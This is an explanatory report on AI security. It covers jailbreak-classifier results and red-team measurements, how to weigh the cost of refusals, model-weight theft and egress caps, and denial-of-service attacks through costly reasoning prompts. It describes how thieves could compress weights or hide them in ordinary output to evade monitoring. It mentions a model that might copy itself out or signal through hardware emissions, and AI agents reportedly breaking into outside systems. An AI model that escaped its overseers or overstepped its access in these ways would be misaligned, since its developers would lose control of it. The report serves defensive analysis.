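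Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. A "serious find" in the table is a jailbreak that gets the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious finds | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
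| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and plausible. If the older classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computation required, and the newer ones add only 3.5 per cent of that amount, the new overhead is about 0.8 per cent, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1 per cent.

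The final system refused 0.05 per cent of requests, just under a third less than the 0.073 per cent refused by the version with separate classifiers in the table. Anthropic advertises a larger drop of 87 per cent, measured from the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. The version in the table probably refused less than that because Anthropic had tuned it differently. Both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

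The evidence that the final system is stronger is weaker still. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions. If testers had found vulnerabilities at the same rate as with the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The bounties and questions also changed between some rounds.

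Bounty hunters can also miss jailbreaks. They found no universal jailbreak for the system with a small and a large classifier, but experts outside the bounty programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system seems to be far cheaper than the others and is probably no weaker.

### What a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means

A service with one billion requests a day would flag 500,000 of them at a rate of 0.05 per cent and 3.8 million at 0.38 per cent.

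Nearly all of these flags could be mistakes even if the classifier is very good, because real attacks are rare. Suppose one request in a million is a real attack and the classifier catches every one, stopping 1,000 attacks a day. At the lower rate, it also blocks 499,000 innocent requests a day, so 99.8 per cent of its flags are wrong.

Blocking flagged requests can be worthwhile even when some of them are innocent. Let q be the share of flagged requests that are real attacks, B the expected harm avoided by stopping an attack, and C the harm done by refusing an innocent request. Blocking is worthwhile if qB > (1 − q)C, or equivalently if q > C / (B + C).

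Suppose a wrong refusal costs $1 in wasted time and lost goodwill, and stopping an attack avoids $1,000 of expected harm. Refusing flagged requests is then worthwhile if at least about one in 1,000 is a real attack.

| Flag rate | Flags a day | Real attacks needed a day | As a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500,000 | about 500 | 0.5 per million |
| 0.38% | 3.8 million | about 3,800 | 3.8 per million |

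With 1,000 real attacks a day, only the system with the lower rate is worth having. If stopping an attack avoids $10,000 of harm instead, both are worth having. These dollar figures are invented. Nobody knows the value of B, because most people who ask forbidden questions would never build a weapon, but a very few might kill thousands. C isn't fixed either, since someone could deliberately trigger the classifiers to get other people's requests blocked.

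The 0.05 per cent figure also covers one month of traffic on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with classifiers for weapons of mass destruction. Innocent and harmful requests are much harder to separate in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may both want to find the same flaw. On Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", which is larger than on earlier models. It also blocks penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system with its owner's permission, until it has better ways of knowing who is asking.

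A mistake in the other direction can be very expensive for the company. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the US government shut down access to Fable 5 a few days after launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of cyber tasks. Anthropic later brought the model back with a new classifier. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it concedes that this classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

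### Ways of measuring strength

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a forbidden answer. It is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on which attacks and requests the tester chooses. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only 59 per cent, yet Sol was one of the two strongest models in an outside test in July 2026. OpenAI attributes its figures to better training of the model itself, so they may leave out much of what the surrounding classifiers would catch.

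An average across categories of harm can also hide a weakness in one of them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of two Anthropic models, covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Companies don't protect every category equally. Davies reports that AISI needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content.

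Expert hours are closer to what a standard like ASL-3 is meant to control. Davies counts a jailbreak as universal if it lets someone carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. The time AISI needed to find one rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Davies credits the gains to engineering work, and found that differences in capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance.

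Hours are an imperfect measure of resistance because they depend on the testers and their tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, beating the same defence may take much less time than the several days an expert used to need.

Cunningham and colleagues count the vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts, which makes it easier to compare rounds of testing that differ in size. But this rate gives careless and skilled attempts equal weight, so a large number of poor testers can make a weak system look strong.

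None of these measures takes account of how much harm a jailbreak could do. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack
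- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

A jailbreak scores 0 if it adds nothing to existing tools, whatever else it can do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across companies. It recommends that companies use shared tests and publish false alarm rates alongside the results. It also recommends separate results for each way of offering a model, since a vetted customer may face weaker safeguards than the public does.

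### Results for 2026 models

AISI still breaks the strongest systems, though it takes longer than it used to. In April 2026 it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. CNAS cites Anthropic's own account that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

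FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, ran the broadest comparison. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested each model against the same 1,500 jailbreaks. The researchers assembled 1,000 at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

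| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of an expert's jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5. For cyber requests alone, finding a working jailbreak at random cost about $24, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). This figure measures how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's toolkit, not its black-market price.

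A newer model is not always safer. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in any of the other four domains.

These differences limit what one company can achieve alone. Someone trying to make a weapon who can't get help from Claude can try Grok, so the public is only as safe as the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough to help. FAR.AI thinks the gap can be closed because the necessary defences are public and other developers already use them.

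### What a test that finds nothing proves

Timm and colleagues warn that passing their test does not make a model secure. Their techniques combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks, of which they tried 1,000 at random. If none of those works, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of the whole collection would, but that could still be about 300,000 jailbreaks.

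They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Such attacks cost too much to run across so many combinations. The result therefore applies mainly to an attacker who uses ready-made techniques and doesn't persist.

The automated grader also makes errors. When the researchers checked it against 600 examples labelled by people, it missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would appear to work on about 76 per cent of them, barely above the 75 per cent threshold. In biology the grader missed 33 per cent, so even a perfect jailbreak would appear to fall below the threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the test did find universal jailbreaks for biology on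 Grok 4.3. Still, the counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely to be too low than too high, and finding none in biology is weaker evidence of resistance than finding none in cyber, where the grader missed only 11.4 per cent.

Both models that resisted these attacks have been vulnerable to others. AI Frontiers mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. AISI succeeded against Fable 5, although Anthropic may have changed the safeguards before FAR.AI tested them. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

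A test that finds nothing is evidence that attackers with similar skill, tools and time would probably fail too. This helps a company that has written its requirement in the same terms, for example that ten experts with the best automated tools should need at least 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The result stops being reliable when the model, the classifiers or the attackers' tools change, so the company has to keep repeating the test. OpenAI does part of this by checking that Astra resists the jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds and running new automated attacks.

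## What does it take to keep model weights from being stolen?

A company can patch a jailbreak after someone finds it but can't take back stolen weights, so the defences have to work before the thief has a complete copy. The measures against criminals and disgruntled employees are mostly familiar from other industries. Stopping a state determined to steal the model is much harder, and the draft standard for doing so doesn't allow for customer access.

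### From an engineer's laptop to the weights

Suppose a criminal gang emails a CV containing hidden malware to an engineer at an AI company. In RAND's scheme, the gang is an OC3 attacker, and a company needs SL3 protection to stop it. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards describes the obstacles such a gang would face there.

The first obstacle is a list of approved software. The engineer's laptop runs only programs on the list, so the malware doesn't start. Traditional antivirus software blocks known malware, so a gang can get past it by writing new malware. Anthropic claims only that its list, together with software that monitors the device for suspicious behaviour, stops less sophisticated malware.

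Malicious code can get past a list of approved programs by coming in with one of them. RAND describes how an attacker replaced one component of a pre-release version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, with a package that extracted sensitive data. A company that had approved PyTorch might have let the package in too. The list also covers only the company's own devices. The attackers who broke into the password manager LastPass captured an employee's password by recording what they typed on a personal computer, then used that password to get into the company's systems.

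At Anthropic, a gang that gets an engineer's password still can't open the weights. The employee must also plug in a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person has to approve each request. The gang would have to deceive or corrupt that person too. The approval rule also makes access to the weights rarer, so the monitoring team has fewer events to examine.

The weak point of a two-person rule is the emergency exception. RAND notes that systems requiring this kind of approval commonly have a second route for urgent access. Some operations or legal staff may also have "break glass" access, such as copies of every encryption key, for emergencies or legal demands. RAND is particularly concerned about these people because their access bypasses many other defences and some of them know little about technology.

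Attackers who can't get approval might try to alter the software that requires it. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a named team responsible for each critical part. To save time, it uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and it says these measures don't slow its engineers significantly. But attackers can write code specifically to mislead an AI reviewer, a threat that Thiergart and colleagues include in their draft standard for SL5.

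### Fewer copies

The gang could also skip the well-guarded copy and look for another. RAND's examples of extra copies include backups, files left over from training, researchers' local copies, and temporary copies that nobody deleted. The security team may not know about some of these. Attackers took Uber's user data from backups that the company kept in a less secure environment. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, 38 times the size of the model in the fictional deployment, because an access token gave more permission than intended.

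The number of copies matters because a thief needs only one. Suppose each copy has a 2 per cent chance of theft in a year, independently of the others. With the three copies that the fictional deployment needs, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent, and with 20 copies it is about 33 per cent. Real copies share many defences, so their risks are not independent and the total would probably rise more slowly. However, a forgotten backup may well be easier to steal than a copy on a serving machine.

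RAND recommends encrypting weights, which also protects stray copies, since an encrypted file is useless without its key. But someone has to keep the keys, so the problem of the legal department arises again.

Companies also need to track the different versions of a model, as well as the copies of each one. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about security at the leading AI companies, lists several kinds of model that companies keep for their own use. Some have no safeguards, because researchers want to measure what the model can do without them. Others have extra training in dangerous skills or deliberate misbehaviour, so that researchers can study it. A thief who takes one of these doesn't have to remove any safeguards. The essay proposes a full inventory of such models and an automatic process for deciding which need stronger protection.

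### Which insiders the measures cover

These obstacles hinder the gang more than the engineer herself, particularly if her job already involves the weights. Anthropic's policy calls an insider "basic" if they have no standing or temporary access to the systems that process the weights, and "sophisticated" if they have standing access or can request temporary access.

These definitions classify insiders by their access to the weights, regardless of skill. A skilled programmer in the billing department is therefore a basic insider, and any researcher allowed to request the weights is a sophisticated one, even if unskilled. Because the ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders from its scope, it excludes everyone who can request access under the two-person rule, though the rule still makes theft harder for them.

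SL3 is stricter than ASL-3 because it is also meant to stop insiders with significant access. Despite the similar names, a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

Anthropic also excludes state programmes that target it specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with state-like resources. It expects testing to show that the model would not make such attackers much more dangerous. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, which a capable state could pursue without Claude. It's much less convincing for a state that wants to use the model to compete with American companies or automate its own hacking.

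### Limiting how fast data can leave

Since any of these obstacles can fail, Anthropic has added an egress cap, which still works when a thief has reached the weights. It depends on the difference in size between a model and its answers. If S is the size of the model in bytes and R is the cap in bytes a second, a thief who can use the entire connection needs at least

T = S / R

seconds to send the model out.

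In the fictional deployment, S is 1 terabyte. An intruder could copy the model in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying it would take about 116 days, and the security team would have that long to notice the intruder, even if the first alarms failed.

Anthropic called its cap preliminary in 2025 and expected the limits to become low enough only over time. Setting a limit had already required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

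The way a company enforces the cap also matters, because an attacker who takes over the network equipment can raise a limit set in software but can't speed up a slow physical link. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the cap Anthropic described in its February 2026 risk report worked at the network level, while RAND's SL4 calls for one in hardware.

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from copying the weights onto a disk and carrying it out of the building. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so a company that relies on a cap also has to control what people plug into its machines and carry in and out of its buildings.

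### Why busy services need a high cap

A public service also has to send its answers out of the building. The fictional deployment produces 1 million tokens a second, or about 4 megabytes of text. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would let through only 25,000 tokens a second, one fortieth of what customers ask for. The company would have to allow at least 4 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the model in about 2.9 days.

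If each of the three sites has its own cap, set just high enough for its share of the traffic, a thief with access to one site needs about 8.7 days to copy the model. A thief with access to all three could copy a different third of the model from each and still finish in 2.9 days. Splitting the service over more sites would lower the cap at each, but every new site needs another copy of the weights.

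Stealing the weights takes less time as the service becomes more popular. If demand grew tenfold and the model stayed the same size, an attacker using the whole channel could send out the weights in about seven hours. A larger model would take longer to steal because it has more data to send, while its answers stay about the same length.

These figures count only the text. Software that streams answers word by word often adds addresses and formatting to each piece. If this came to 100 bytes per token, the service would send 100 megabytes a second, enough bandwidth to steal the model in under three hours. The company should place the cap close to the machines that hold the weights, where the answers are still compact, and add the formatting after the answers pass the cap. Logs and error reports from those machines must fit under the same cap.

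Thiergart and colleagues suggest further ways to reduce output, such as removing the model's private reasoning before sending an answer, or sending only the combined results of many runs. If three quarters of the tokens in the example were private reasoning, removing them would reduce the output to 1 megabyte a second and lengthen the theft from 2.9 days to 11.6.

### How compression and monitoring change the sums

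A thief can shrink the weights before sending them by rounding them. The example uses one byte, or eight bits, for each weight, so rounding to four bits would halve the size of the file and rounding to two bits would quarter it. Rounding makes a model less capable, especially at two bits, but the thief may accept a worse copy or try to repair it with further training.

| Rate at which data can leave | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Half size | Quarter size |
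|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 58 days | 29 days |
| 1.3 megabytes a second (text from one site) | 8.7 days | 4.3 days | 2.2 days |
| 4 megabytes a second (text from all sites) | 2.9 days | 1.4 days | 17 hours |

The company can also compress the model's output. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 131,072, the company can send the token's number in 17 bits, or just over two bytes, instead of four bytes of text. This would cut the necessary cap almost in half and raise the shortest time for a full copy from 2.9 to about 5.4 days. Ordinary file compression would probably save more, because text is repetitive.

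If the thief used the service's whole output, as assumed so far, customers would get gibberish and complain within minutes, so he would want to hide the weights among genuine replies. He could open his own accounts and have the weights sent to them disguised as answers. If he took 1 per cent of the service's output this way, he would get 40 kilobytes a second and need about 289 days for a full copy, or 72 days for one a quarter of the size.

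Monitoring determines how much of the channel he can use and for how long. Let u be the rate at which he can send data without anyone noticing, d the time until the company notices and stops him, and k the factor by which he has compressed the model. The theft fails if

u × d < S / k

Suppose the company is confident of catching any theft within a week. It can then allow up to about 1.65 megabytes a second to leave and still prevent the theft of a full copy. If the thief rounds the weights to four bits, the copy is a quarter of the size and the limit falls to 413 kilobytes a second. The fictional deployment sends 1.3 megabytes a second from each site, so a cap at that level would stop a thief who broke into one site from taking a full copy, but not a four-bit one.

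The company also needs to track the total amount of outgoing data over months, because a thief who stops for fear of discovery can return for the rest while the same weights are in use. Thiergart and colleagues recommend tracking these totals, looking for unusual traffic patterns, and searching for data hidden in ordinary-looking output. Replacing the model regularly would also help, since pieces of an old model can't be combined with pieces of a new one.

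A cap can therefore make theft over the network impractical for a quiet research system, with little help from other defenses. On a busy public service, it mainly gives the company a few days to catch the thief, and its value depends on how good the monitoring is. Anthropic says it wants limits low enough that removing the weights "before being detected is very difficult", an aim that fits both cases. It adds that it may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

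### The draft standard for stopping states

Thiergart and colleagues start from that position in their March 2026 draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together engineers from AI companies, data centre firms and government security specialists. They assume an attacker in RAND's OC5 category, with 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

The task force wants leading companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The first version of the standard therefore covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. A later version will add the many ordinary controls that SL5 needs, mostly from existing US government standards.

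The outermost layer is the building, for which Thiergart and colleagues adapt the rules that US intelligence agencies follow for rooms where staff handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Staff may not bring in wireless devices.

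Even the chip racks need shielding against side-channel attacks that pick up the hardware's faint radio signals. The draft calls for 100 decibels of shielding across a wide range of frequencies, which reduces the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model might deliberately vary these signals to communicate with the outside.

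The network inside the buildings is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can connect several sites, including ordinary research offices, if each one meets all the requirements.

The weights sit behind a second barrier, in areas the draft calls weight enclaves. Each enclave contains only the machines that need the weights, such as those that train or run the model, and has to fit within one facility. Each also has a physical limit on outgoing data. Two enclaves may not connect directly over a network, so anything too large for the limit has to travel between them on encrypted disks.

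Researchers need to try out new code quickly, but untested code gives attackers a good way in. The second barrier is meant to allow experiments while keeping untested code out of the enclaves. Experiments, including those the AI runs itself, take place in confined environments on the wider network. Machines inside an enclave run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively there.

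Signing each program may still not be enough, because a compromised computer might run approved, individually harmless operations in an order that gradually leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chips could check the order of operations, or that companies could examine and approve operations only in larger bundles. Current AI chips don't protect against this kind of attack. The draft therefore urges companies to talk to chip makers now, since new security features must be in the design before manufacturing begins.

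For links between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. A case in RAND's history of hidden flaws supports this requirement. American and German intelligence secretly owned the encryption company Crypto AG and weakened the devices it sold. Customers who had added a sound second device from an unrelated company would have kept their messages secret. However, the link stops if either device fails, and the draft leaves the question of spares for later.

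People are the hardest part of protecting model weights. The draft divides staff into five levels by how close their work brings them to the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and those at the top two levels also have interviews about their character and reliability. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

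Thiergart and colleagues admit that a private company can't investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and say that companies may need help from the state to reach SL5.

### What the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues don't give the most important number, which is how low the limit on outgoing data should be, because it depends on the size of the model and the time a company is willing to allow. They also concede that the limit works only if the model is much larger than everything that has to leave the enclave.

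They are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against such an attacker, even with both encryption devices. If no one can, companies would have to give up training one model across distant sites or find a very different way to do it. One speculative option is to carry updates between sites on disks once a day. A courier carrying one terabyte a day would move an average of 11.6 megabytes a second, over 100 times a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, and would therefore become an obvious target.

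The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify that a building meets the rules, whereas the government inspects its own secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether such a certificate provides meaningful assurance. Self-certification seems a poor way to save money against an attacker with $1 billion, especially when the company is racing competitors and the security chief reports to people who want to win.

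Another open problem is that a model might try to copy itself out of the company. The draft treats such a model as a kind of insider but includes no measures designed specifically for that case. Many of its other measures would still help, because a data limit, for example, slows a model as much as it slows a person. The concern has become less theoretical now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their AI agents broke into secure outside systems, as Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from autumn 2026.

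### Why the draft can't protect a public service

The draft builds on a government catalogue that tells organisations how to separate their publicly accessible components from the rest. Thiergart and colleagues mark this "not applicable" because an SL5 network has no such components. A company could use its model for research on such a network, but members of the public could not send it questions.

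An enclave protects a model's weights only while every copy stays inside it. If a company also runs copies in ordinary data centres to serve paying customers, a state will attack those data centres instead.

Thiergart and colleagues instead have in mind a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They expect that such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and that rival states would have strong reasons to steal the model. Losing the public service might be acceptable to that company, since it could keep its strongest model in the enclave and sell access to a weaker one.

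*Closing the AI Security Gap* also argues for securing internal models first, since the most capable and dangerous ones probably never reach the public. It sets a lower bar, roughly the ability to stop RAND's OC4 attackers, and warns that a design that ignores the cost to companies and the people who have to work under it will lead to more inaction. The lower bar seems the better goal for the next year or two, because a company that has only just put SL3 measures in place can make several easier improvements before it builds windowless rooms. But it would have to order the chips and plan the buildings now if it wants to reach SL5 by 2029.

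### Known thefts

There is little public evidence that anyone has broken into a leading AI company and stolen its weights. Alper reports few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights, but many complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic about distillation by Chinese companies. The leaks of Meta and Mistral models, which RAND described in 2024, are still the clearest examples of companies losing control of their weights.

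Other break-ins have come close to weight theft. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reached the model using access the company had given to a contractor. The essay also mentions two accidents at Anthropic the month before, one of which exposed source code for Claude Code.

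None of these was a theft of weights. The people who reached Mythos Preview used the model without permission, but no one has reported that they took the weights. The incident still shows how access through a contractor can defeat careful security elsewhere. RAND describes the same pattern at the retailer Target, where attackers first broke into a heating and ventilation company and used its access to reach Target's network.

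The lack of known thefts is fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen model weights, because they would probably try to sell them, demand a ransom or boast. It is much weaker evidence that states have not. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and an intelligence service could use its copy without revealing that it has one.

The lack of any publicly known theft is less reassuring if thefts usually stay secret. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a state had stolen weights from a leading company. If such a theft had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public, hearing of none should reduce the estimate to about 4 per cent. If it had only a 10 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 28 per cent. These figures are invented, but the second case seems closer to the truth, since most of the state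 attacks that RAND's experts knew of had never become public.

In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights. He also asked about their defences against such attempts. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. According to Alper, the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

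Full answers would be very useful because outsiders currently have no count of attempted or successful thefts. The answers would still leave out any attempts the companies failed to notice.

### What level have the companies reached?

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says it met its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. At the time, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, at the low end of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected to need. It was also still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, any one of which could be enough for a thief.

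Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's early plans for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. The company also holds several general security certificates that required audits, and it hires professional attackers to test its defences. But the report doesn't describe what the auditors or attackers found, and a customer can't learn from a general certificate whether a gang with $1 million could reach the weights.

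Independent assessments of developers' security rest on little evidence. In a study of how to protect algorithmic know-how rather than weights, RAND cautiously guesses that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* goes further and puts the leading companies' security at roughly SL3, but has no audit or test to support this. By its account, Anthropic has one SL4 measure, the list of permitted software, and its egress cap partly meets another.

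The same essay concludes from the incidents at Anthropic that the company's basic security is poor. That seems inconsistent with an SL3 rating, but both could be true, because a company can guard its weights well and still be careless with a contractor's login. On the available evidence, the leading companies probably have many of the controls that SL3 calls for, but nobody outside them has shown that any of them could stop every attacker SL3 covers. There is even less reason to think they could stop a state that targeted them specifically.

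A firmer answer about SL3 may soon be possible, because auditors can now check a company against RAND's list of 262 controls. On RAND's timetable, a company that began when the list came out would finish between February and August 2027.

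## What can put an AI service out of action, and what keeps it running?

A company usually learns of an outage within minutes, because customers complain, but it may never find out that someone has copied its weights. Accidents also matter much more for outages than for weight theft, which is deliberate. A service can stop because a cooling pump failed or an engineer made a typing error.

### Causes of disruption

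| Cause | What happens | Who or what can bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of traffic | Requests arrive faster than the service can handle them | Anyone who can rent or hijack enough computers |
| Costly requests | A modest number of requests each use a great deal of computation | Any customer |
| Stolen account | An intruder runs up a bill or uses up the victim's allowance | Anyone with a customer's password or key |
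| Fault at a shared supplier | A cloud, network or login company fails, and its customers fail with it | Usually an accident |
| Sabotage | Someone damages software, data or machines from inside | An insider, or an outsider who has broken in |
| Physical damage or power loss | A building loses its power, cooling or machines | Weather, worn-out equipment, armed attack |

Hardware failure is the most routine threat to keeping an AI service running. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guide from NIST, reports that hardware in the newest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. The number of machines is enough to explain this. If a site has 10,000 accelerators and each lasts five years on average, five or six fail every day. Operators need software that automatically moves work off broken machines, and customers should then rarely notice the failures.

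Sabotage can be much harder to repair. Each server has a small management processor that lets administrators restart it remotely, and an intruder who controls that processor can do the same. Guo and Tomlinson also warn of malicious code in the low-level software that starts a computer. It can survive a full reinstallation and even a new disk, so restoring the server from a backup may not remove it.

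A stolen account mostly hurts its owner. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a thief who uses a customer's key to send one request a second, each producing 17,000 tokens, adds about $15,000 a day to the customer's bill. The service stays up, but the customer's own product may go down if the bill reaches a spending limit and the provider cuts off the key.

A government can also switch a service off, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, and spare hardware does not prevent this.

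### Why some requests cost so much more than others

Most web pages cost roughly the same to serve each time. A language model keeps writing until it has finished, and a reasoning model first writes out its working, which may be much longer than the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_r + L_out)

where L_in, L_r and L_out are the numbers of tokens in the question, the reasoning and the answer, and κ is the cost of one token. The sender chooses the question, and through it influences the other two. On a flat monthly subscription, the provider pays for the difference.

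In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) also uses "sponge" for attacks that keep a language model from ending its answer.

Costly requests delay everyone behind them by more than their share of the work would suggest. For a single server that takes requests in order of arrival, with arrivals at random, the average wait is

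W = λ·E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

Here λ is the number of requests per second, ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy, and E[S²] is the average squared time per request. Because the times are squared, one 16-second request adds as much to E[S²] as 256 one-second requests.

If a server receives an average of 0.7 requests per second and each takes one second to process, the average wait is about 1.2 seconds. If one request in 100 takes 16 seconds instead, the server has only 15 per cent more work, but the average wait rises to about 6.4 seconds. Real AI servers reduce this effect by processing many requests together, but their memory and processing time are still limited.

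### Attacks on reasoning models

Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that make other models reason for a very long time. They tested the puzzles on seven open models and three commercial ones from 2025 (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3). The responses averaged 18,759 tokens, though results varied from about 2,700 on one model to 31,000 on another. With the shortest puzzles, 60 tokens of input produced about 17,000 tokens of output on average.

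They also tested two detectors on the open model Qwen3-32B. One examined the question, and the other read the first 2,000 tokens of the response.

| Prompts | Average response | Flagged by either detector |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 1,394 tokens | 0% |
| Competition mathematics | 12,662 tokens | 1.1% |
| Hostile puzzles | 19,698 tokens | 1.6% |

The hostile puzzles cost 14 times as much to answer as factual questions but only about 1.6 times as much as real mathematics problems, and the detectors flagged the puzzles and the mathematics problems at nearly the same rate. This makes such attacks hard to block by inspecting requests, because blocking the puzzles could also block students' hard but legitimate problems, which the provider has promised to answer.

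To measure the effect on other customers, Liu and colleagues simulated a server with eight accelerators that handled one request at a time. They replaced 10 per cent of a stream of factual questions with hostile puzzles and varied the maximum response length.

| Longest response allowed | Computing time taken by hostile requests | Fall in harmless requests served per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
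| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

These figures imply that, at the 32,000-token limit, a hostile request took about 16 times as long as a harmless one. When only 1 per cent of requests were hostile, they used 20.7 per cent of the computing time.

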